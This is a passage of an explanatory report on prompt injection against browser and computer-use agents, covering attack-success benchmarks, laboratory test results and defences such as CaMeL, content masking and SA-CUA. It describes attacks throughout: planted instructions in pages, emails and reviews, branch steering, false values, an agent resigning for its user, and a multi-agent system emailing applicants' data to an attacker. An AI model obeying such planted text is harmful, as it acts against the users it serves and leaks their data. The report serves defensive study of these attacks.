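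A majority vote of three language models determined whether the agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. The vote matched human judgements in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completion.

Two of the eight agents controlled a whole computer through Anthropic's software. The other six controlled only a browser, through an open-source program. The table shows how often five of them completed the planted task, in per cent:

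| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Computer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

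Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates of the first two agents to Anthropic's defences, which combine training against prompt injection with an extra layer in the software. But Sonnet 3.7 appears in both groups, so the model's training is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The extra layer may explain it, or the difference may arise because browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's code, and models tend to follow typed text more than text in images. The two groups also faced different test cases. On Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 did worse with Anthropic's software than without it, although 23 cases split between two groups are too few to support a firm conclusion.

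Some attacks failed only because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. On the BBC pages, a browser agent using GPT-4o attempted the planted task 94.7% of the time but completed it only 49.1% of the time. A more capable model that attempted the planted task as often would have done more damage.

Adding a protective instruction to the system prompt had no significant effect overall. It lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and website and raised them for others. The benchmark's two main scores cover only the planted task, so they wouldn't have shown whether the prompt also made the agents worse at their assigned tasks.

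A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent attempted the planted task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked it to summarise them. Sending a message is a normal part of replying, so an instruction to send another does not stand out. The two Claude agents that controlled a whole computer recognised fewer than 16% of the email attacks, while Sonnet 3.5 recognised about two-thirds of the attacks on the Booking.com and BBC pages. Cao and colleagues suggest that pop-ups look less credible on the BBC's site because they are unusual there.

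The newest model in these tests was GPT-5, from 2025, and the tests used fixed attacks. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do, or of how much an attacker could gain by adapting.

### Attack rates from the laboratories

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports attack success rates for the Claude extension for Chrome, with and without safeguards. The attacker was an adaptive program that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first preview lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

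These rates are shares of all attacks, so a 1.4% rate means an average of 1.4 successes per 100 attempts. Anthropic says that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that, when the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

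If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰). The attacker needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, so the chance of success must have varied widely between cases. The attacker probably succeeded quickly in some cases and failed on every attempt in others. A company can therefore learn little from an average rate about its own use of an agent, which could be one of the weak cases.

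The next generation did much better. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that resistance to prompt injection had improved the most among its safety tests of Claude Opus 5 as an agent. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios (0.977¹²⁹). Attackers can also look for scenarios unlike those tested. OpenAI similarly warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

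A bug bounty can widen the search for weaknesses by paying outsiders to find them. By June 2026 Anthropic was running one that covered coding, computer use and browser use, alongside its adaptive tests.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that situation as text that users paste in themselves. When a clerk pastes a customer's letter into the chat, the letter becomes part of the clerk's own message, which normally has authority. A pasted screenshot is also part of the user's message, so the weakness might extend to images.

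Cheaper models matter too, because companies use them for repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that one such model, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The results are less encouraging for agents that browse the web, which are mostly exposed to the second kind of attack.

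OpenAI also trains its agents against an automated attacker, which it describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is OpenAI's AI browser. The attacker proposes a planted instruction, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again, several times. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

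In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and gave it to all Atlas users. The post does not include an attack rate from before or after the change.

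Google has published less. It described targeted training against prompt injection for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which can operate a screen, but had not backed this up with research or test results, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. Google describes the defences around the model in much more detail.

### Screening what the agent sees

Many products add a classifier that looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that reaches Claude in the browser, including hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and adjusts Claude's behaviour when the classifier finds something. Google's *Computer use* describes a screenshot scanner that developers have to turn on themselves.

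False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for someone reading a single document, because agents see many pages. Even at Claude Opus 5.5's false-alarm rate of about 4% in the *BrowseSafe++* tests, an agent that visits 25 pages during a task would average one false alarm. If each alarm stopped the work, few long tasks would finish without help. Anthropic's post gives no false-alarm rate for its own classifiers, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with the fall from 7.6% to 1.4%.

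### Chrome's checks on actions

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google protects the Gemini agent in its browser. The planner, which reads web pages and chooses actions, uses spotlighting and was trained on known attacks. Google assumes that a page can still mislead the planner, and places further checks between it and the browser.

The first is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each proposed action. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action but not the page, so instructions planted in the page cannot reach it directly. If the action does not serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner has to try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

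The second check limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that is not exposed to web content decides which sites are relevant. The design has one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also click and type. Content from unlisted sites, such as an advertisement embedded in the page, never reaches the model. Google's first version had only the second list. The browser also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an agent could leak private data by putting it into an address.

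Suppose the clerk asks the agent to order a dehumidifier for the flooded house, and a customer review on the shop's page contains a planted instruction. If the instruction is to open the clerk's email, both checks should stop it, since email has nothing to do with buying a dehumidifier. But the agent can read the review, because it is on the shop's own site. If the review steers the agent towards an overpriced model, the agent puts a dehumidifier in the basket, which is what the clerk asked for. The critic would probably approve this, as it would if the review had simply made a false claim about the product.

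The critic therefore works best against actions unrelated to the user's task. In VPI-Bench, agents were more likely to attempt a planted task when it resembled the user's own, and those are also the attacks a critic would be least able to detect. Hiding the page makes the critic difficult to manipulate, but it also removes the information needed to detect that a cheaper dehumidifier was on sale.

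Chrome also runs a classifier on every page while the planner works, and blocks actions if the classifier flags the page as an attempt to manipulate the agent. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything. Google tests the system with automated attacks and pays up to $20,000 to outsiders who break through its security boundaries. Parker doesn't report how often attacks succeed or how often the checks block legitimate actions, but Google expects to adjust the checks to reduce unnecessary friction.

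### Asking the user

The user is often the last check before an agent takes a serious action. Chrome asks the user before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model never has direct access to saved passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, the agent tries to ask for permission first, or leaves the final step to the user.

The rule for sensitive sites is more reliable because ordinary software checks a fixed list. Deciding whether another click is important enough to need permission can require a model's judgement, which may be wrong.

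Confirmation works well when the action is obviously wrong. A user who asked for an out-of-office reply would presumably refuse to send a resignation letter. Harmful actions that look right are harder to catch, such as a payment of the expected amount to an account number the user doesn't know by heart. The user sees the proposed action, but the instruction behind it may be hidden, as it was in Comet.

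Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading. Suppose an insurer's agents ask staff for 2,000 confirmations a month, and two of these come from attacks. Someone who approves everything makes the right choice 99.9% of the time and gets no warning about the two attacks. Checking each request properly for 15 seconds would take more than eight hours a month. *The Next Web* makes the related point that an agent that often stops to ask may save little work.

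OpenAI advises Atlas users to review confirmation requests carefully and to give specific tasks rather than broad ones, such as dealing with everything in an inbox. In comments reported by VentureBeat, Willison objects to making ordinary users responsible for spotting attacks. Neither OpenAI nor Parker reports how often users refuse a harmful action, so it is hard to know how well confirmation protects users in practice.

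OpenAI also recommends using the agent while signed out of websites whenever possible. This works even if nobody is paying attention, because an agent that isn't signed in to the clerk's email account cannot send a message from it, whatever it reads. The drawback is that the agent can't answer the clerk's emails.

### Whether anyone can solve it

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects to make attacks harder and more expensive, but thinks the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

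Earlier that month David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had reached a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters part of a database command where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

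David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. David C also advises developers to log failed actions, since attackers usually need several attempts, and to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

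After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers, and contrasted this with OpenAI's statement. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Separating commands from data protects a database against every injection attack, including those nobody has thought of. A test with no successful attacks shows only that known attacks now rarely succeed, which may be enough for ordering a dehumidifier but not for managing a company's bank accounts. Determined attackers still succeed in other settings, even against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the agent-swarm tests.

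David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. This is hard to apply to a screen, which can show the user's own files, a company's web page and a stranger's message at once. An agent that has read a stranger's email would lose the right to send anything from the user's account, including the reply the user asked for. To let the system still send email, a developer would have to use separate components for reading and sending.

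## Keeping the untrusted parts of a screen away from the model that acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one model to read strangers' text and another to act for the user. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one for sending email, but never sees text that a stranger could have written. The reader sees that text but has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take over the reader at any moment, so the rest of the system has to stay safe when that happens. Google also calls a model in Chrome a planner, but that model reads web pages, so it is not a planner in Willison's sense.

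Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes messages between the two models. If a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as email-1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of email-1. The controller gives the email to the reader and stores the reader's summary as summary-1.
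3. The planner asks the controller to show summary-1 to the clerk.

The planner works with the names and never receives the text they stand for. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the reader only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories before passing it to the planner. Several later systems depend on this exception.

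Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". Such an assistant would be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that let a stranger's text reach the planner would undo the protection.

### A plan written in advance

The design also had a flaw that Willison had missed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner would then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted instruction.

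Google DeepMind's CaMeL addresses this flaw (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The planner turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted content arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. A policy for the email tool can then allow known addresses and make the system ask the user about any others.

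CaMeL therefore protects both the control flow (which actions the agent can take, and in what order) and the data flow (which values go into those actions). Protecting the data flow takes more work, because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users still have to check the requests for approval.

The record of sources also has to be passed along when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the work, and the last sent messages. An instruction planted in the database could not affect the agent that fetched it. But the coordinating agent put the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated that text as an instruction from its user, and the agent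 emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The team's solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels lower the average success rate only slightly, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it.

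### Why a screenshot breaks the separation

These designs suit agents that use named tools. A planner can write "send an email to this address" without seeing any emails, because the tool always does the same thing. A computer-use agent instead clicks on points on a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point, so a policy about clicks alone would do very little to limit the agent's actions.

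A model has to look at the screen to find where to click. Suppose the clerk asks an agent to order the cheapest dehumidifier from an online shop, unless its reviews mention leaks. The shop wrote the menus, the prices and the "buy" button, while strangers wrote the reviews and the advertisements, but a screenshot puts all of it into one picture. The planner needs that picture to find the button, but seeing it also exposes the planner to anything planted in the reviews.

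### Planning before seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use by never showing the planner the screen. The planner writes the whole program before the agent takes its first screenshot, including what to do if a cookie notice appears, a page fails to load or a button is missing. As the program runs, the reader looks at the screen, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a login page is open, and returns the positions of buttons. Its answers determine which of the planner's branches the program takes, but cannot add new ones.

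Such plans are long for computer use, averaging 213 lines of code and 40 branches, about half of which went unused in any one run. On AgentDojo, where agents use named tools, CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines and about four branches. The computer-use planner also needed detailed guidance on checking the screen before each action. A system using the small open model UI-TARS solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with this guidance, compared with 11 without it.

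Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks linked to Claude Sonnet 4.5's results without the defence. The defended system solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to someone using an agent to order a dehumidifier, who would not want five attempts. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

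The fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still mislead the reader about which branch to take. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement that resembled a routine notice led the agent to a site the attacker chose. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent stayed within the plan. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the reader's answer did not reliably stop these attacks.

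The reader can even cause harm without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison planted content on a forum page where the agent was supposed to vote for a post. The program ran as written, but in four of five runs the reader returned the position of the button for voting against a different post, and the agent clicked it.

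### Covering what strangers wrote

A browser draws a web page from a structured description called the Document Object Model (DOM), which usually shows which part is a menu and which is a list of reviews. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses the DOM to cover the untrusted parts before the planner sees the page. For example, a shop marks its reviews as untrusted in the page's code, and the planner sees a labelled box in place of each one. The planner can still read the prices and find the "buy" button, so it doesn't have to plan everything in advance.

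If the planner needs something from a covered box, it sends the reader the box's label, a question, and the type of answer it wants. There are five types:

| Type | Example question about a review | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the reviewer mention a leak? | Yes |
| Whole number | How many months has the reviewer had the machine? | 7 |
| Decimal number | How many litres does it collect a day? | 9.5 |
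| Date | When did it break? | 2026-03-14 |
| One of a fixed list | Is the review positive, negative or neutral? | Negative |

For numbers, the planner also has to give a minimum and a maximum. Software discards any answer that does not fit the type. The reader can write out its reasoning, but the planner receives only the answer.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on 100 tasks across ten imitation websites. Half the tasks required information from covered boxes. Three models did about as well with the defence as without it. The defence raised the median cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the planner had less clutter to process.

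In tests on GitLab, a website where programmers share code and report problems, strengthened versions of existing attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a protective prompt, and never with the boxes covered. This zero is stronger evidence than a zero from a model trained to resist attacks, because covering the boxes hides an instruction from the planner however cleverly it is worded.

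But the guarantee depends on correct labels. When the team left just the description that contained the attacks uncovered, the attack success rate rose to 6%. The guarantee also depends on the site's owner being honest, since the owner could put an instruction in the menu.

### What a number can and cannot carry

Suppose a review of the dehumidifier contains an instruction to open the clerk's email, and that instruction takes over the reader completely. The planner has asked how many months the reviewer has had the machine, with a maximum of 120. The reader can only return a whole number from 0 to 120, so it could give the wrong number, but it can't pass the instruction on to the planner.

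Several answers together could carry more information than one, so Nikolić and colleagues limit each box to five questions per task and each list to ten options. Five such questions have at most 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of answers, fewer than the 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four lower-case letters. The limits also stop a planner from spelling out hidden text one letter at a time and so rebuilding the attacker's sentence in its own prompt.

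A false answer can still do damage. If the planner asks whether a review mentions a leak and the reader wrongly answers no, the clerk gets a leaking dehumidifier. Nikolić and colleagues had a model play an attacker with full control over the reader's answers on GitLab. Most of the harm was wasted work, but the attacker could also make the agent change the wrong project or give the wrong person access to one. The wrong-project attack worked because the planner asked about each covered project name in turn, checking whether it was the one the user wanted, and stopped at the first yes.

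They suggest asking about all the names at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. For reviews, asking about each one separately also helps, because an instruction in one review cannot change the reader's answers about the others. An attacker would have to plant many reviews to change the overall result.

Of 41 kinds of GitLab task, four were impossible with typed answers such as numbers because they needed text, such as the names of a project's top contributors. For these, the system shows the text to the user, who can approve, edit or reject it before the planner sees it. This restored performance to the undefended agent's level, but security then depends on the user's attention.

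### Revealing only what is trusted

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, reverse the approach with SA-CUA, a system that covers the whole screen and then uncovers the parts there is reason to trust. It reads the screen through the accessibility tree, a description of windows, buttons and text that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. The tree describes desktop programs as well as web pages, so SA-CUA can also work in an email program or a spreadsheet.

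Text counts as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change it. On the shop's page, the word "Reviews" above the list is trusted, but the number of reviews beside it is not, because customers change it by posting. A language model writes the rules for each kind of page in advance. It sees the tree's structure without the text, so a planted sentence cannot influence the rules it proposes. The model reads the text in a final check, but it can then only delete rules, so an attack could at worst leave more of the screen covered.

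The planner cannot click on a covered area or type into a covered field. It can send the reader typed questions, as in Untrusted Content Masking, but it normally receives a name for each answer instead of the answer itself, as in Willison's original design. It must have the value checked before using it in an action with consequences.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and with their adaptation of CaMeL for computer use. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The first three rows are tests with attacks, and the last two are tests without them.

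| Test | Undefended | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction separate from the task | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| Planted instruction presented as a step of the task | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| False value in place of the right one | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Desktop tasks from OSWorld | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Nikolić and colleagues' imitation websites | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

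No attack succeeded against either defence. Against the undefended agent, 4.8%, 46.2% and 43.6% of attacks succeeded in the first three tests. CaMeL did badly on the second test because its planner had to write the program before seeing the page, so it could rarely use information that appeared only on the page. It completed 37.3% of the tasks when the user's request named everything needed, but 9.0% when the request described what was needed without naming it.

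SA-CUA did worse in the last two rows, completing about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Untrusted Content Masking had preserved nearly all of the performance on the same imitation websites, but with hand-made labels, different models and a planner that could see typed answers. In successful runs, SA-CUA's planner also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or the equivalent of 4.2 times as many after discounts for repeated text.

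A strong model may not need this separation. Seip and colleagues tested ten of their attacks that they considered hard on two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a confidential sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten fixed attacks are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to Opus 5, but the results do show that the tasks lost under SA-CUA are a real drawback. Whether to accept that drawback depends on how much harm a single successful attack could cause.

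### Checking a value against another source

Suppose a user asks an agent to search a forum thread for a Python package that prints coloured text. A post there recommends termcolor, but an attacker could have replaced that name with the name of a malicious package. Both are ordinary package names, so checking the answer's type would not tell them apart.

Asking another model whether the name looks right would not be safe either, because a name can be made long enough to contain an argument for itself. SA-CUA's check keeps the value away from the model that decides what to expect:

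1. The reader finds the package name in the post. The planner learns only that it now has a value of the type "package name".
2. The planner, which knows the user's request but has not seen the post, lists packages that would do the job. In this example it can list five.
3. Ordinary software compares the name from the post with the list. It requires an exact match, apart from trivial differences in form.
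4. If the name is on the list, the planner sees it and can install the package. If not, the planner has to try another check or give up.

An attacker who controls the post can make the check fail or pick another package from the planner's list, but cannot get a malicious package name accepted unless the planner had already listed it.

The right source for checking a value depends on the value. Finding termcolor in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, would prove nothing, because anyone can add a package there. For the system monitor htop, SA-CUA accepts a match in Ubuntu's software archive, where only trusted maintainers can add packages. This keeps out an attacker's own software, but a match doesn't show that the user wanted htop. SA-CUA checks a colleague's address against the user's contact book.

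A failed check can also lead the agent to the right source. In one run, a thread gave a software project's address with one letter wrong in the owner's name. The address conflicted with the model's own knowledge, so the agent searched GitHub, which hosts the project, and installed the genuine version.

Seip and colleagues also tried removing these checks, letting the planner see typed answers directly, and allowing clicks on covered areas. Attacks then succeeded in 1.5% of the tests with planted steps and 3.8% of those with false values, compared with none before. Covering the screen had already stopped most attacks, and the checks stopped the few that remained. But without the checks, the agent completed 98.5% of the tasks with planted steps, up from 80.0% in the matching run. On the other tests, the completion rate fell, partly because the agent had also lost its tool for uncovering buttons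 it needed.

SA-CUA can fail when a value it needs appears only in untrusted content. In one task, the agent had to send $100 to a supermarket using the account number in the user's past transactions. The test treated that page as untrusted, and nothing else could confirm the number, so SA-CUA failed while the undefended agent made the payment. An insurer could avoid this by keeping its own list of builders' account numbers. Without one, the clerk would have to phone the builder.

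SA-CUA also checks the user's request before it starts. If someone asks it to "follow the instructions on screen", it sends the request back, because it would have nothing outside the screen to check the instructions against.

### Missed labels and extra labels

If software mislabels a review as part of the shop's own page, the review's text reaches the planner, and a single planted review may be enough for an attack. The agent may also fail to find the cheapest dehumidifier if the software mislabels the shop's "sort by price" button as a review, because the button is then hidden from it.

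Seip and colleagues measured both errors on 160 screens, where people had labelled 20,744 elements by hand. "Free text" here excludes things such as prices and dates, which cannot hold an instruction. The figures cover the web pages only, in per cent:

| Labelling method | Model writing the rules | Strangers' free text left visible | Trusted elements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1 | 5.2 |
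| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| Untrusted Content Masking | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7 | 4.7 |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 56.3 |

On a shop page with 20 reviews and 40 elements of the shop's own, Untrusted Content Masking at the Qwen rates would leave about nine reviews visible and cover two of the shop's elements. SA-CUA would cover every review and about 31 of the shop's elements.

The difference comes largely from what happens when no rule applies. Untrusted Content Masking uses rules to choose what to cover, so anything they miss stays visible. SA-CUA hides everything its rules don't uncover, including pictures that are missing from the accessibility tree.

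Nikolić and colleagues' main experiments used labels made by hand, so the 44.1% does not apply to them. They expect site owners to supply such labels, and found that 15 to 30 short rules were enough for each of three large sites. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules, it did much better than the models in the table. Their figures imply that it missed about 7% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com, 11% on GitLab and none on Reddit. They counted kinds of element, such as "comment", rather than individual comments, which may explain part of its advantage over those models. Even a 7% miss rate is too high for a guarantee, because an attacker could look for the kind of element that the rules miss.

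SA-CUA's zero result did not hold when the team applied rules written for one kind of page to another kind on the same site, where 4.8% of strangers' free text became visible. SA-CUA therefore reuses rules only on pages whose addresses follow the same pattern, and writes new ones for other pages. The reused rules could still fail if a site changed its layout without changing its addresses.

### A small program for each action

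*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) combines a covered screen with CaMeL's idea of fixing a program in advance. Its planner writes a new program for each action, so it can respond to changes on the screen. The program specifies what to ask the reader and how the system may use the answer, and the planner cannot revise the program once the answer arrives.

This allows the agent to handle free text without reading it. If a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description, the program fixes the action as typing and the target as the description field. The system finds that field on the covered screen, then inserts the review. If the review contained an instruction to change the product's title, the instruction would end up in the description as ordinary words. In the tests, 47.6% of the questions put to the reader asked for text, which Untrusted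 Content Masking would have had to show to the user for approval.

Across 6,000 runs on imitation websites, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL. It used about 10% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. These runs contained no attacks. The argument for its security is instead a proof, which assumes that the labels Choudhary and colleagues wrote by hand are correct. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the reader's answers are true.

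### A picture without labels

Untrusted Content Masking, SA-CUA and Secure-CUA all need data besides the screenshot to identify where each part of the screen came from. On a web page this is the DOM, and in a desktop program it is the accessibility tree. Both record origins that the screenshot doesn't, such as whether a sentence belongs to a review.

A scanned claim form has no such structure, and neither does a photographed prescription or a street scene. If the clerk opens the form on screen, the accessibility tree describes the buttons of the program displaying it, and SA-CUA treats the page as untrusted, so the planner sees a toolbar around a black rectangle. Some images come with a separate record, such as DICOM annotations stored outside the pixels or a blank copy of the insurer's form. Without such a record, the whole image has to go to the reader, and the planner sees none of it,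 just as CaMeL's planner sees none of the screen.

For the claim form, this can still work:

| Text on the form | What the reader returns | What the system can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy number | A ten-digit number | Compare it with the insurer's records |
| Date of the damage | A date | Enter it, after checking that the policy was in force |
| Amount claimed | A number | Enter it as the customer's claim |
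| Description of the damage | Text that the planner never sees | Copy it into the description field |
| Planted sentence telling software to approve the claim | Nothing, because the planner did not ask for it | – |

The reader can safely follow the form's note about writing dates as day/month/year, because it can return only a date, whatever instructions it follows. If the planted sentence is part of the description, the system will copy it into the insurer's records. The sentence has no effect there until another agent reads the record. That agent must also treat the description as untrusted, or the insurer will have the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

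The method gives much less protection when a brain scan has a false report printed on it. A doctor wants to know whether there is a tumour, so the planner sends the reader a yes-or-no question. The reader processes the false report along with the scan and answers yes because of it. The answer has the right type, and the planner can't check it against a second source unless the hospital has one.
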